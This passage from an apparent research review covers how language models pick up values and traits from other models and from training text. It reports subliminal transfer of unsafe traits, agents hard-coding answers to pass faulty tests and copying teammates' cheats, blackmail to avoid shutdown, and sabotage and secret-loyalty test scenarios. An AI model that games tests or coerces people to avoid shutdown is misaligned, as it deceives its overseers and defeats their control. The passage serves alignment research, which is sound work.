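$$-\sum_i \alpha_{Li}\sum_p\bigl(w_L^{p}-w_i^{p}\bigr)^2$$

The learner is penalized for differing from other people, and more so for differing from those the learner cares about most. The best weight to give each principle is the average of the weights other people give it, with each person counted according to how much the learner values them. If a child values her mother at 0.8 and her uncle at 0.2, and her mother gives family a weight of 0.4 while her uncle gives it 0.1, the child settles on 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

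Her new weights then change whom she values. A child may start out attached only to her mother, but if her mother cares about their group, the child comes to care about its other members too, and their weights enter her average. A child strongly attached to her caregiver ends up with the caregiver's values, while a weakly attached child ends up with values closer to the group's average.

This suggests an answer to Potapov and Rodionov's open question of which agents a learner should treat as mature. The designer would choose the first caregiver, and the learner's trust would spread from there to other agents. But the learner would copy a bad caregiver just as readily. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that a moral exemplar can make a society more impartial within a single generation, and that a demagogue can make it narrower. The child also copies the weight that the caregiver gives to its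 own interests, so a machine that learned this way would be as self-interested as its caregiver, like the agent that wanted onions in its own pot.

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of its inputs, so averaging can't take a learner's values outside the range already present in its society, whichever caregiver it has. If nobody in a society gives strangers a weight above 0.1, no learner that follows this rule ever will. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues conclude that external alignment can't explain where new moral ideas come from, such as those behind the growing support for women's rights or same-sex marriage.

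They therefore add a second rule, *internal alignment*, by which learners adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. Their example is a father with homophobic views who discovers that his own child is gay. By his principles, he should care about the child much less than he does. He can reduce the conflict by giving less weight to the group he used to identify with and more to people in general, which also makes him value other gay people more. Conversely, hatred of one person can turn the learner against a whole group.

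Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated this over many generations in a society that cared mostly about family and its own group. When 25 per cent of the agents in each generation formed an attachment to someone at random, impartial principles became dominant after three generations. When agents formed attachments mainly to those they met most often, who were usually from their own group, the same change took about ten generations. Without internal alignment, the society's principles hardly changed, however many attachments formed.

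Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that machines could learn values as their model does, by starting with general principles and taking the weights partly from people. External alignment would be fairly easy to build, but it would reproduce the average of what the machine's teachers already believe. To improve on that average, the machine would need attachments to individuals that go beyond its principles, like the father's love for his child. The model takes such attachments as given, so it doesn't explain how a machine could acquire them or how its designers could ensure that they widen its concern for others rather than narrow it.

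## Experiments on language models that pick up traits from other models

Potapov and Rodionov assume that an infant agent will take good values from a mature one. Language models already learn from each other all the time, because developers train new models on the output of older ones and put several models to work on the same task. What one model picks up from another can be one of three things:

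- It may only *copy in context*, imitating something in the text in front of it. The effect then ends with the conversation.
- Training may change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that a trait shows up in every later conversation.
- It may adopt a value. This takes more than a lasting habit, because the model should also pursue the aim in unfamiliar situations and when something else pays better.

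### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning* in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls, trained a "student" model on the remaining lists without telling it that it loved owls, and asked for its favourite animal. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students of a neutral teacher. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, and one student proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity.

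In these experiments the teacher and student had the same base model, GPT-4.1. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises a mathematical argument by Cloud and colleagues for why this matters. If two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output moves its weights in roughly the same direction as the other's have moved, whatever the output is about.

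A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's liking for owls from numbers alone. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. The number a model writes is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Training the teacher to like owls raises its b to 1, so it writes 1. The student is then trained to write 1 as well, and ordinary training raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each. It ends up with half the teacher's liking for owls, though it was trained only on numbers. In a different model, the liking for owls might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect the numbers, and the same training would leave that weight at 0.

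In the owl experiment, however, the teacher's weights hadn't moved at all, because it got its preference from an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this case. They compared the teacher's activations h with and without the instruction and took the average difference over many prompts x:

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\operatorname{mean}_x\bigl[h(\text{instruction},x)-h(\text{neutral},x)\bigr]$$

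Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed this component from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the component to a model with no instruction, that model's students did acquire the preference. For four of the 16 animals they tried, including rabbits and frogs, adding the component never made the model name the animal, and no student acquired those preferences.

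It is less clear what in the numbers carries the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation (2026)* notes that shuffling the numbers eliminated the effect in earlier work. But Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number, and some of the effect survived. 40 to 92 per cent of it remained in Pythia, a family of small research models, and 5 to 36 per cent remained in another family.

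### How far the effect reaches

Traits transfer much more strongly when the two models share a base model, but they can also transfer when the base models differ. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning (2026)* describes a Qwen student and a Llama student that learned from the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. The Llama student, which had never named cats before, did so in only a few per cent. Each setting had a single run. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students and found some transfer between every kind of pair they tried. Among the Pythia students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of naming the target animal was 35 percentage points when the models shared a base model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both their starting weights and the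 order of their training data.

Sharing a base model mattered much less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With this kind of training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Developers often train small models on a larger model's probabilities, so this case is realistic.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the resources needed for training by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on instead. They found that the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. One student whose teacher loved wolves named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the conversation opened with the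 same standard sentence as in training, and in 13 per cent without it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary. But the dependence on wording makes the trait look more like a response to particular prompts than a stable preference.

A student may learn to mention something its teacher loves or hates without picking up the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) gave some teachers a love of cats and others a hatred of them. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-haters named a cat in 39 per cent of their answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of cat-lovers and 8 per cent for the original model. The attitude did carry over with the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson called it their favourite 65 per cent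 of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students of one that hated it.

Subliminal learning is therefore a lasting change from training, and at most a partial adoption of a value. The student never infers the teacher's values. This complicates value learning if the mature agent is a machine, because its owners could check every training example it produces and still pass on a flaw that none of the examples mention. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation (2026)* reports such a case, in which student agents picked up a teacher's preference for an unsafe action from examples that were all safe. Traits should not pass this way from a human teacher, who shares no weights with the student.

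### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six commercial models whose weights did not change during the experiments. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong. For example, if a test requires 2 + 3 to equal 6, a correct program fails it, and an agent can pass only by writing a special rule for that sum. The instructions prohibited such rules and required agents to report a task that they couldn't complete honestly.

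GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's last program and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Most of this increase came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included this sentence, and agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 cases when theirs did not.

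Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The agents weren't randomly assigned to what they saw, but Vaid planted cheats in later experiments and got similar results. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy cheats most may depend on the setting.

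The agents may have treated acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Most agents still cheated, so permission can't be the whole explanation. The cheat also showed them a way to pass, when every honest program they could write was bound to fail. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewer's verdicts went on to cheat.

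Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The habit depended almost entirely on having the earlier conversation in context, as one would expect if the agents were copying from it. Training a model on the accepted programs could make the habit permanent, but Vaid didn't test this.

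The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the programs of six neighbours, without any labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. With a second programming problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so whether a cheat spreads evidently depends on the task.

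### Good conduct spreads by argument

Honest examples had little effect in these experiments. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14 per cent of the time, while agents with an empty file never cheated. A note in the file from an honest agent that had given up on the task also made almost no difference.

Warning the team worked better. When an honest agent posted a message in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. In an experiment with one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These cheats had no label. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

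Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, set out to spread good conduct. Two teams of five agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and in each round each team discusses its move and then votes. Each team gains by defecting, but both lose if both defect. Hsing and colleagues trained one model on a stronger model's arguments for cooperating and put it in a team with four ordinary models. The team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent.

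To find out why, they let the trained agent announce its vote but not argue for it. Cooperation was then 38 per cent. The agent's extra vote and the example it set therefore account for about 13 of the 37 points gained, and its arguments account for the rest.

Hsing and colleagues also took teams that had reached a high level of cooperation and replaced the trained agent with an ordinary one. Cooperation fell from 93 to 64 per cent, still well above the original 24.8 per cent. But they picked teams that were already cooperating, and the remaining agents could see how the previous round had gone. Continuing to cooperate after successful rounds is a sensible strategy and needs no change of values. The ordinary agents' weights didn't change either, so this is again an effect of context, though it lasts longer than a single copied move.

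The method works equally well for spreading bad conduct. An agent trained to argue for defection lowered the cooperation rate of a team of Llama models from 62 to 13 per cent. The agents had no way to test whether a persuasive teammate deserved to be followed, a problem that also arises when agents choose whom to learn from.

### Human text as observation

A language model's largest source of other agents' behaviour is the text on which it first trains. Learning from this text resembles watching people, because the model learns to predict the next word they wrote but gets no reward from them and can't ask them anything. Its training penalty is the number of bits needed to record the text using its predictions, so training favours short descriptions, as Potapov and Rodionov's theory does.

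As in that theory, attributing aims to people helps with prediction. A model will predict a landlord's and a tenant's letters about a broken boiler better if it has picked up that the landlord wants to save money and the tenant wants heating. Text also contains things that a camera would miss, such as people's reasons, regrets and complaints about each other's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to these, but a learner that starts with the right assumptions about people can learn from them.

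Having learned to predict both letters, the model has no reason to side with the landlord or the tenant. It can continue either one's letter. The same is true of the saints, fraudsters and fictional villains in its training data, so it ends up with a model of a great many people's values before it has any one set of aims. What it does depends on which character it takes itself to be writing. In simplified form,

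$$P(\text{action}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_k P(\text{character }k\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{action}\mid\text{character }k)$$

Suppose a prompt describes an AI system that is about to be shut down and could prevent this by blackmail. A scheming science-fiction machine would blackmail someone 90 per cent of the time, and a conscientious assistant 5 per cent. If the model assigns each character a probability of 0.5, the probability of blackmail is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 48 per cent. If it assigns the schemer a probability of only 0.1, the probability of blackmail falls to about 14 per cent, even though the model's information about scheming is unchanged.

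Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test where the AI could sabotage research if the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that in situations its safety training doesn't cover, the model behaves like the AI systems described in the text it was trained on.

### Training text about well-behaved AI

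If that is right, adding better characters to the training text should improve behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

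| Training text | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most because it covers topics that the added documents didn't. A model could do well on the first group of questions by remembering the documents, which described similar situations, but the improvement was just as large on the other topics. A difference also remained after Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same training to be helpful and safe assistants and prompted them to behave that way. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one given good examples. *Alignment midtraining for animals (2026)*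 cites a similar result for cheating, in which documents stating that language models rarely cheat made a model cheat less, and documents stating the opposite made it cheat more.

These changes last, but they were measured with multiple-choice questions, which test what a model predicts an AI would do or what it is willing to endorse. Kutasov and colleagues instead tested what the model did in simulated workplaces where it could use tools. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

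They also compared learning from good examples with learning from reasons. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave had little effect, reducing its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant only advised people about their own dilemmas, worked equally well. This suggests a problem for any method in which the learner only watches, because a good action can have many explanations, including that the agent never noticed the chance to misbehave. A stated reason rules out some of these explanations.

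In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly a model holds values learned from documents. The model's task was to choose a crew for a trading voyage. They first trained it on 190 million tokens (word fragments) about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, even when this costs more. They then trained it on 8,192 practice decisions in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 13 per cent if 164 of the practice decisions (2 per cent) favoured profit over the charter.

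The collapse would make sense for a learner that treats its training as evidence of what its trainers want. Among the practice decisions, only the 164 exceptions gave evidence about which motive was correct, because the rest fit both. If the documents had made the charter a million times as probable as profit, and each exception was twice as likely under the profit motive, twenty exceptions would have been enough to cancel the charter's lead. An agent that had adopted the charter as its own aim would not give it up so easily, and might resist correction if the charter were wrong.

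The model also learned the rules unevenly from the documents. In another test, the practice decisions followed the charter but involved only five of its seven rules. The model obeyed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had never read about the charter.

In conversation, the model that had seen the 164 exceptions could describe the charter, and endorsed it, about as readily as the model that hadn't. But it had become less likely to follow the charter when doing so cost more. Baines and colleagues saw the same difference between statements and choices in a model they trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to reason in writing before each decision. That model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.
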